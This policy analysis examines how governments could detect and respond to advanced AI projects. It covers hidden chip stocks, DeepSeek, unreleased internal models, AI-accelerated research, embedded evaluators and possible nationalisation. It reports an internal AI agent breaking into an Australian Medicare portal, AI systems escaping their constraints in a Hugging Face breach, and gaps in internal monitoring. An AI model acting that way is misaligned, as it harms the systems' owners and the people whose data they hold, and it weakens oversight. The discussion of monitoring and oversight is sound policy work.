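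A government may also have bought its chips before anyone was looking for them. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips and may refuse to let outsiders count those in military data centres. An honest government might refuse for the same reasons as a dishonest one, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a covert project.

A secretly funded project still needs chips, but foreign governments can only estimate how many a state makes for itself. Suppose they estimate that China makes a million chips a year, give or take 20%. China could then be making 200,000 more than they think, enough for several clusters well above the smallest size that satellites can detect. Foreign companies know how many chip-making machines they have sold to China, which helps other governments narrow the estimate, but China can also build its own.

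Chinese companies still seem to have too few domestic chips. Saif Khan, a former US National Security Council official, told Reuters that their reliance on smuggled Blackwells pointed to a "massive shortfall", according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Khan was arguing against allowing the sale of another Nvidia chip to China, but the companies' efforts to get foreign chips support his claim of a shortfall. Even with a market shortage, though, a government could still give its own project the first 10,000 chips.

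### Training across scattered sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that training spread over many small sites could exceed existing compute thresholds at added cost. Chip registries and whistleblowing are the strongest remedies because neither depends on finding a large building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

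### DeepSeek before January 2025

Much of what a government would have wanted to know about DeepSeek was public. High-Flyer, a quantitative trading firm run by Liang Wenfeng, set it up in 2023. In August 2024, engineers from the two companies published a paper describing a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The next major paper, in December, reported that DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with American export limits, and sales to China were legal until late 2023.

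Specialists had noticed DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote about one of its earlier models in May 2024, and the newsletter *ChinaTalk* published a translated interview with Liang that November. Nvidia had even better information. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2026) cites company records showing that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. According to one record, V3 had needed only 2.788 million chip-hours, which is 57 days on 2,048 chips.

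On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned through problems before answering and came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The White House said that President Trump saw the model as a "wake-up call" and that the National Security Council was looking into it, according to Slashdot's *White House 'Looking Into' National Security Implications of DeepSeek's AI*, which reposted an Axios report. Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, later told Congress that DeepSeek's impact had surprised Washington even though its research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. He compared this to the surprise over a phone Huawei released in 2023.

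DeepSeek's training run was small enough to seem unimportant. Its 2,048 chips needed only two or three megawatts, well below the size at which sites can be found reliably by satellite. By DeepSeek's own figures, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the one in President Biden's executive order. American outbound investment rules have a lower threshold, but they apply only to American investors, and the money came from High-Flyer.

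Export controls may also have made officials too confident that Chinese developers would stay well behind. In CFR's *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition*, the interviewer attributes much of the alarm to the belief that DeepSeek had succeeded without the most advanced Nvidia chips. Rising efficiency made this less surprising than it seemed. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much. These are averages across each company's models on one test, so they may understate what was new in V3 or R1. But they give little support to the idea of a secret DeepSeek method far better than everyone else's.

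American intelligence agencies may have followed DeepSeek closely without telling the public, but any warnings they gave did not prevent the public surprise. If they were not following it closely, they missed a company that was publishing its methods. Either way, more data on buildings or chips would not have been enough, because someone also had to recognise how capable a modest cluster had become.

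### What later inquiries established

The most widely quoted figure for DeepSeek's chips, 2,048, covers only the training run for V3. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 60,000 chips in total. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* breaks this down into 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a slower model made for China. Measured by peak 8-bit speed, the total is equivalent to about 28,000 H100s, and the V3 cluster was about 7% of that. The 60,000 figure is an analyst's estimate rather than an inventory, though the House committee relied on it in an April 2025 report.

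The inquiry also found that High-Flyer had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek, according to CyberScoop. The committee concluded from corporate filings that Liang controlled both companies and that they had links to state-connected hardware distributors and a Chinese research institute (Claims Journal, 2025). It asked Nvidia to list every customer in China and South-East Asia that had bought at least 500 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said its Singapore revenue reflected billing addresses, often for subsidiaries of American customers, rather than shipments to China.

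In its 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China cites the Chinese military's later use of DeepSeek's models as evidence of the company's "true nature". The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests, because anyone can download the models. But the letter does show that a supplier's ordinary checks could have revealed little, since DeepSeek was on no American blacklist and no public record identified it as a military contractor.

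American officials seem to have followed DeepSeek's next model more closely. In February 2026, before the model's release, a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained it on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China. According to the Straits Times, the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, and the official would not say how the government knew. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

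In November 2026 some evidence of which chips DeepSeek had used emerged from its models' published weights. A research group called Unemployment Labs searched the weights for traces of the random numbers that training starts from, which depend partly on the chip that generates them. The group tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express. The method matched DeepSeek's V3 to the H100's generation and V4, released in April 2026, to Blackwell.

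This supports the official's claim about the type of chip, but not the claim about Inner Mongolia. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the companies could have rented Blackwells in countries such as Malaysia. Barik explains in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI models?* that the chips that generated the starting numbers may not have done all the training. The group estimated that five training runs by Chinese companies together needed between 7,000 and 22,000 Blackwell chips, with a central estimate of 12,000. Even the highest figure is about 0.1% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The method also requires a copy of the weights, so it cannot identify the chips used to train a model whose developer does not share them.

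## How a known project's progress could escape notice

A developer can hide its best work without hiding any chips. A government that had mapped every data centre a company uses, and obtained the electricity bills and rental contracts, would know roughly how much compute the company has. It would still not know what the company's newest model can do, because the company may have shown that model only to its own staff.

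### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can follow a company's released models, its revenue and its power use. Tests of a released model set only a lower limit on what the developer can build. Revenue depends on how much customers use the models already on sale, so it can rise quickly without any technical progress, and a much better model earns nothing until the company sells access to it. Power use is even less informative because it does not show what the chips are doing.

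The company's own staff have much better evidence of its progress. They have test scores for unreleased models, they know which new research methods have worked, and they can see how much of the research is now done by AI systems. The last may matter most, because AI systems that do research could speed up a company's progress without a new building or share sale.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts internal use with public release, after which problems become visible and companies often respond with improvements. According to the paper, internal use produces no such signals, and most legal obligations begin only when a company releases a system. The claim about signals is slightly too strong, since an unreleased model can cause trouble outside the company, as one did in Australia in June 2026.

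### Models that only staff can use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. It gives two reasons a company might keep its best systems to itself. AI researchers are the company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a system that can do their work may be worth more used internally than sold. A released model also helps competitors, who can use it in their own research. If the first company to build human-level AI would gain a lead nobody could close, it would have little reason to share its tools along the way.

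Their evidence was thin, as they acknowledged. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. METR, an auditing non-profit, has since identified a 2022 Anthropic model that the company never released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It may not be the model the employee described.

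A fixed delay before release hides more when progress is faster. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. With a six-month delay, the best internal model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)) as the best public model can. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same delay hides an eightfold difference.

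By late 2026, Stix and colleagues' prediction had partly come true. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had still not released when METR reported on them on 5 November. But Anthropic and OpenAI both continued to release new models. They need customers' money to pay for compute, and Anthropic's commitments of nearly $900 billion make it hard to imagine the company leaving the market. Safe Superintelligence is an exception. Its stated plan is to offer a single product, a safe superintelligence, so a government watching it would have no intermediate products to test.

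Outsiders can't easily measure the gap, even for two of the best-known models of 2026. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, and Anthropic had still not released it when Lohn testified to the US-China commission in April. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September. OpenAI therefore had Astra at least 27 days before those customers. These dates don't show when staff first used either model or when any government first got access to it, so they can't be used to measure how far behind officials were.

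### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Satellite images and electricity bills would not have shown the change. But the company used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and Claude still worked under human supervision. The figures also measure work rather than results, so overall progress may hardly change if Claude mostly leads the easy projects.

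The best evidence about results came from METR, whose researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. They found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, they estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that in turn build better ones.

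Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the two figures could both be roughly right. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as productive. In practice, human review of code had become Anthropic's bottleneck by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

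The twofold estimate is open to doubt. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR itself warns that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and may not extend to messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look higher. METR's staff disagreed among themselves. Earlier forecasts were also lower, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

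The unreleased models affected what METR could conclude. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise a steady rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This modest change is well inside the confidence interval, so an outside analyst with only the public models would have been uncertain rather than badly wrong.

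Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about the cause of the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible and will apply to any future report on the same subject. A developer has the most reason to withhold the evidence that a government most needs to judge the speed of progress.

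Full access does not settle every dispute either. Anthropic plans to strengthen security and monitoring once its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR said after METR's report that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. The answer depends on whether speedup from causes other than AI counts. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been progressing 1.2 times as fast without AI. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say by exactly how much.

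### What happens during a policy delay

If capability grows exponentially, a government can work out how much it will change while officials deliberate:

growth during the delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a twelve-month policy process. If the best models could complete 16-hour tasks when legislators began drafting a law, the best models could complete 128-hour tasks, equal to more than three working weeks, by the time the law took effect. The table shows the growth for other delays and doubling times.

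| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 84 days | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 12 months | 3.3× | 8× | 64× |
| 18 months | 5.9× | 23× | 512× |

An eightfold rise in task length does not necessarily mean an eightfold rise in danger or military value. A law can also anticipate systems that do not exist yet, for example by letting an agency change a threshold without new legislation. The calculation is most worrying for rules that name a specific capability, because that capability may be ordinary by the time the rules take effect.

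Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, broke into a statistics portal while researching medical spending. The portal was run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the breach happened on 18 June (19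 June in Australian time) and that the company gave no notice until 10 September, about 12 weeks later.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents that the government tabled in parliament.

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It found the breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
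- OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. It used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.
- Staff at the agency read the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They took the portal offline that evening.
- The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it the same day.

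As with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, most of the delay came before the developer identified the incident, so a reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days after OpenAI identified it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

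Albanese said the inquiry would examine why Australian government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Once officials knew about the incident, they initially classified it as low impact and treated it as an ordinary security flaw. On 19 September, a ministerial staff member had to ask whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute.

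A developer also may not know what its own unreleased models are doing. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. A company can only disclose what it has noticed, and monitoring that misses an agent's misbehaviour may also miss signs of what the agent can do.

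### Whether governments could react to a fast takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some researchers think automated research could make this period so short that governments would have no time to respond. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the reasoning of Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, who thinks perhaps only a few dozen people drive the most important innovations in AI today. If a company built an AI system as good as the best of these people, it could run thousands or millions of copies at once. The copies would design a better system, which would do the next round of research faster.

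Estimates of the effect vary widely. Research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast, while Davidson has suggested that capabilities could grow a thousandfold within a year. At that rate, they would double about every 37 days and grow almost fivefold during a delay as long as the Australian one. In 2023 OpenAI warned that such a burst "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Stix and colleagues add that it could happen entirely inside one company and give its leaders great power before anyone outside understood what had changed.

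One reply is that research needs chips to test new ideas as well as researchers to think of them, and a company cannot double its chips or its electricity supply in 37 days. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has considered whether shortages of chips and energy could slow progress, but thinks this unlikely because progress has not flattened so far. That is weak evidence that it never will, particularly when the buildings needed to continue it take years to construct.

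METR's findings are a better reason to doubt that compute will keep progress slow. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. But Anthropic was still getting more compute throughout the period, so the findings do not show how long progress could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. A doubling of speed is also far short of a thousandfold leap.

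Another reply is that employees would talk. Hundreds or thousands of them would see that their company's models had suddenly become much better, and some might tell a journalist or an official. But a short takeoff gives them less time to do so. With the earlier illustrative odds for 1,000 informed people, the chance of a leak falls from 63% over a year to 22% over three months. A dramatic change might make employees more willing to speak and officials less likely to dismiss them, but a warning would help only if it came early enough to act on.

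### What embedded evaluators can see and whom they can tell

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company for weeks or months, with access to its staff and unreleased models. They could shorten the delay without relying on leaks. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators had often had limited access to models, limited information and little time. In an earlier METR pilot, any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

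The newer arrangements vary a great deal.

| Evaluator and company | Access or subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
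| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. If Anthropic removes something from a METR report, METR can publicly dispute the removal without revealing the content.

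OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. METR will study misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise because they are brief, restrict whom evaluators can talk to and exclude the company's internal messages. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things.

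Money can compromise evaluators too. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for a separate evaluation, and the two companies already have a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind.

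Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic has compared its system to bank supervision, but regulators employ the permanent inspectors they place in the largest banks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's right to publish but mentions no duty to report to any government. Officials may therefore have to wait for the same redacted report that a rival government can read.

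Evaluators can still inform governments in other ways. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about AI agent incidents on 30 September. Investigations take time even with good access. METR published its findings on Anthropic's research about twelve weeks after it began to examine the data, and at least one of the three unreleased models finished training while METR was still working.

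## How a government responds to a leading project on its own soil

A government has more ways to act on an AI project at home than on one abroad, because its courts have jurisdiction over the company's staff, buildings and bank accounts. Its options range from monitoring the company to taking ownership of it.

| Response | Main legal power in the United States | Likely trigger | Chinese counterpart |
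|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Orders for information from the Federal Trade Commission or under the Defense Production Act; voluntary tests | A new model, or a large purchase of chips | Algorithm filings; Communist Party committees inside companies |
| Contracts | Procurement law | A capability that officials want to use | Procurement and state investment funds |
| Security requirements | Contract terms, rules on classified information, export controls on technology | Theft, or fear of it | Data-security and state-secrets laws; limits on travel |
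| Control of release | Export controls in some cases, but no general licence | A dangerous capability | Security assessment before a public launch |
| Compulsory orders | Title I of the Defense Production Act | War, an emergency or a refusal to supply | Defence mobilisation law |
| Partial control | Shares or vetoes that the government negotiates | A company's need for money or approval | "Golden shares", small stakes with special rights |
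| Full nationalisation | A new act of Congress, with compensation | A disaster, or a rival close to a decisive lead | Expropriation in the public interest, with compensation |

The stronger American powers are older than modern AI, and it is uncertain how far they would apply to it. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It could probably move a government order for chips to the front of Nvidia's queue. Nobody knows whether it could force a developer to train a model or to drop its limits on how customers use its models.

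Officials have the least power over release, because no federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted weights that a developer published for anyone to download.

Partial control has recent precedents in other industries. In June 2025 the US government let a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel on the condition that the government receive a golden share, which gives it a veto over some of the company's decisions. Two months later it converted chip subsidies into a stake of about 10% in Intel. At Anthropic's November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10% stake would cost $150 billion.

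Full nationalisation would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, which for Anthropic would be about 5% of annual US GDP. The purchase would include few chips, because Anthropic rents most of its compute. Officials would have to keep paying the cloud companies or take over their data centres too.

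### Predictions of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that there would be "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One of his main arguments concerns security.

1. A finished model is a file. A rival that copies it gets the results of all the money and chips that went into it.
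2. Research methods are nearly as valuable. Aschenbrenner puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, so a two-year lead in methods is worth about ten times as much compute.
3. Private companies cannot protect either one from a determined state. He cites an unnamed expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights even after a company's crash programme of security, if theft were its top priority.
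4. Only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks and draw on the experience of its intelligence agencies. Officials will eventually find the risk unbearable and demand a crackdown.

This is a better argument for government help than for a government project. The National Security Agency could vet a company's employees and test its networks by attacking them, while the company kept its owners and commercial plans. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect, and his list of successful thefts by states includes 22 million American security-clearance files. He also expects strict security to slow research, perhaps by 10%, and a single company may refuse to accept that delay while its competitors continue at full speed. Applying the same security rule to all of them would solve that problem without a change of owner.

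In a 2024 paper on "soft nationalisation", Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect the US government to add controls on AI companies one at a time, such as security rules, oversight of management or limits on foreign business, until it has the influence it wants. The companies would remain privately owned. The prediction is hard to test, because almost any new rule could count as a step towards it, and they gave no probabilities.

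*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that a national project, whoever owned it, would need a new site designed for security, because retrofitting could not make existing data centres secure enough. Harris and Harris, who run the American consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed over 100 people, including special-forces operators, laboratory staff and constitutional lawyers. Many components come from China, where someone could tamper with them, and replacing those suppliers would take years. The project would also need a plan for passing some of its benefits to the public, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person could use a superintelligence unchecked.

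Harris and Harris expect officials to recognise the need for such a project abruptly, but construction of a secure site has to start long before then. Strict vetting would make the project harder to staff, because by their account a large fraction of researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals. They say all the leading laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated by Chinese intelligence, though much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews that outsiders can't check.

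One argument is that China may, at any given time, know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, because American agencies aren't allowed to spy freely on American companies, while Chinese agencies can try to. This is plausible for unreleased models, although American officials can openly demand documents and foreign spies can't.

### The 34% forecast

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop held to quantify these predictions. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy attended. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and two large AI companies.

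The organisers asked participants to suppose that the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that a project led by the US government builds and acquires it. Such a system would let a team do in one week what would take ten weeks without any AI developed after 2022. To count as the leader, the government must decide when development starts and stops, and must receive the finished model to use as it sees fit.

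The workshop used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Participants made private estimates, saw one another's figures and reasons under pseudonyms, studied historical data, argued about their differences and then revised their estimates. The organisers averaged the results instead of asking for a consensus. The average central estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. Forecasters averaged 28% and policy experts 40%.

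The historical data covered 35 American technologies in five groups. The government led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the past advances in AI. A statistical tool that weighted the groups equally gave a 59% chance that the government would lead the new system. Most participants raised their estimates after seeing the data but stayed far below 59%. Four thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan.

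They also divided the 34% among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | Officials need not choose a winner | Rivals may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company gets funds and some legal protection | Officials would have to choose a winner |
| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% | It could hire staff if the state banned private work | Government laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
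| Nationalisation during the project | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand it | Public opposition, and staff might resign |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | It is a quick response to a rival's advance | Companies already want to build the system |

Nationalisation and compulsion together account for only 7 of the 34 percentage points, although a consortium could include a nationalised laboratory. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it.

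The forecast covers only some forms of heavy government control, so extensive soft nationalisation could occur without making its answer "yes". For example, it would not count a case in which the president received daily reports on a company's training run and could stop it, but let it finish and the company kept the model. It also would not count a law that made the company hand over a copy of a model it had trained on its own initiative. The 34% assumes that the system arrives in the United States by 2035. Someone who thought that only 50% likely would put the overall chance of such a project by then at 17%.

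The group had only eleven people, and the workshop hardly changed their minds. Their first estimates explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones. Only two studies support the accuracy of similar methods over decades. A wide interval is therefore appropriate, and the difference between 28% and 40% is too small to show that the experts knew something the forecasters didn't.

Participants also disagreed about whether officials would notice the system in time. One thought the government would probably be well aware of progress inside American companies. Two others thought it more likely to nationalise a company after seeing impressive results than during a training run, when officials might not realise what the run would produce. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by late 2026 makes the question more pressing. The estimate measures something different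 from the workshop's tenfold threshold, but Anthropic achieved this speedup without a government project, and the public learned of it from an evaluator the company had let in.

### How large a national project could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a post for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that if the United States pooled its private chips, it could carry out a training run of at most about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 500 times the largest known when they wrote. They assume the project would have enough money and political support, and examine whether it would run out of chips or electricity.

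One of the two compute estimates starts from the Apollo programme, which took 0.8% of American economic output at its peak. The same share of 2025 output would be $244 billion a year. If the government spent that for three years, with 80% going on hardware and chip performance per dollar improving by 30% a year, a 100-day run would use about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. This assumes 8-bit operations at 40% of the chips' maximum speed.

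The other method projects Nvidia's sales and adds up the chips that American owners would have, about 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho say these could perform around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Under the speed assumptions of the Apollo calculation, they would perform about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, which is closer to the headline figure.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now plan to spend about three times the Apollo comparison's $244 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI. A government would therefore add more by forcing companies to combine their chips than by providing money. Berg and Ho estimate that combining chips would, by itself, multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring its growth forward by about a year.

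Electricity looks like a bigger obstacle than they suggest. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, less than the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that American companies already planned to install in 2027. But they assume 40% utilisation, and their total adds up only if they reduced the chips' power in the same proportion. The power drawn by chips in use doesn't fall in proportion to utilisation. At full power the same chips would need about 18.5 GW, nearly the total capacity of all 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's November 2026 data.

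No known site comes close to holding such a cluster. Even the New Mexico site is projected to hold less than a fifth of it at the end of 2028. A national project could link many sites, or use the Defense Production Act to have its orders for turbines and transformers filled first, but in December 2026 it would have only a year left to meet the 2027 date. Berg and Ho also acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply while making the project seem more urgent, and that engineers need time for smaller trial runs before they risk a very large one. A run 500 times as large also might not produce a model 500 times as useful.

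Such a project would be hard to miss because of its size. Officials at home would know about it because they had ordered it, and a rival could see its cooling towers.

### What the US government did in 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had not nationalised an AI developer or started a project on this scale. Its main interventions were lighter, and most of those with a known cause were responses to AI capabilities or to an incident.

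| Intervention | What officials did | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute with Anthropic, from February | Threatened compulsion, then tried to exclude the company from federal work | Capability, and Anthropic's limits on its use |
| Executive order on pre-release testing, June | Offered voluntary tests | Capability, especially in cyber operations |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed in September | Investigated several developers | Unclear |
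| White House Accord, 29 September | Obtained voluntary promises | Incidents and public pressure |
| Super Intelligence Force, from October | Demanded incident reports and began a review | Incidents and competition with China |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, public in December | Advised two companies on disclosure | Capability |

The Pentagon came closest to forcing a company to comply, and it did so to use a model more widely rather than restrain it. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the military be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic refused, or to label the company a supply-chain risk, which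 would keep it out of military contracts.

Dario Amodei replied in a public statement on 26 February that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic kept its limits, and the next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

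The dispute is some evidence for soft nationalisation, because the government tried to use its position as a customer to change a private company's policy. But its control did not grow smoothly, since Anthropic refused, a judge intervened, and the penalty was to stop buying from the company. A government that wanted to take over the leading project would probably not have started by banning its own staff from using it.

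The White House Accord was much less demanding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists its four commitments: internal controls on what models can do, internal teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. According to CNA, at the December meeting the companies also promised minimum internal standards and aimed to have a board committee review compliance, both by 31 January 2027. The companies would appoint the people who check them, and officials would learn only what the companies or their auditors passed on.

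The most obvious reason for the accord is a series of incidents. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) describes several cases in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, beginning with a July breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Voters who feared for their jobs were also pressing lawmakers to slow AI down. Trump resisted stricter rules, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. A voluntary accord let him respond to the incidents without imposing a slowdown.

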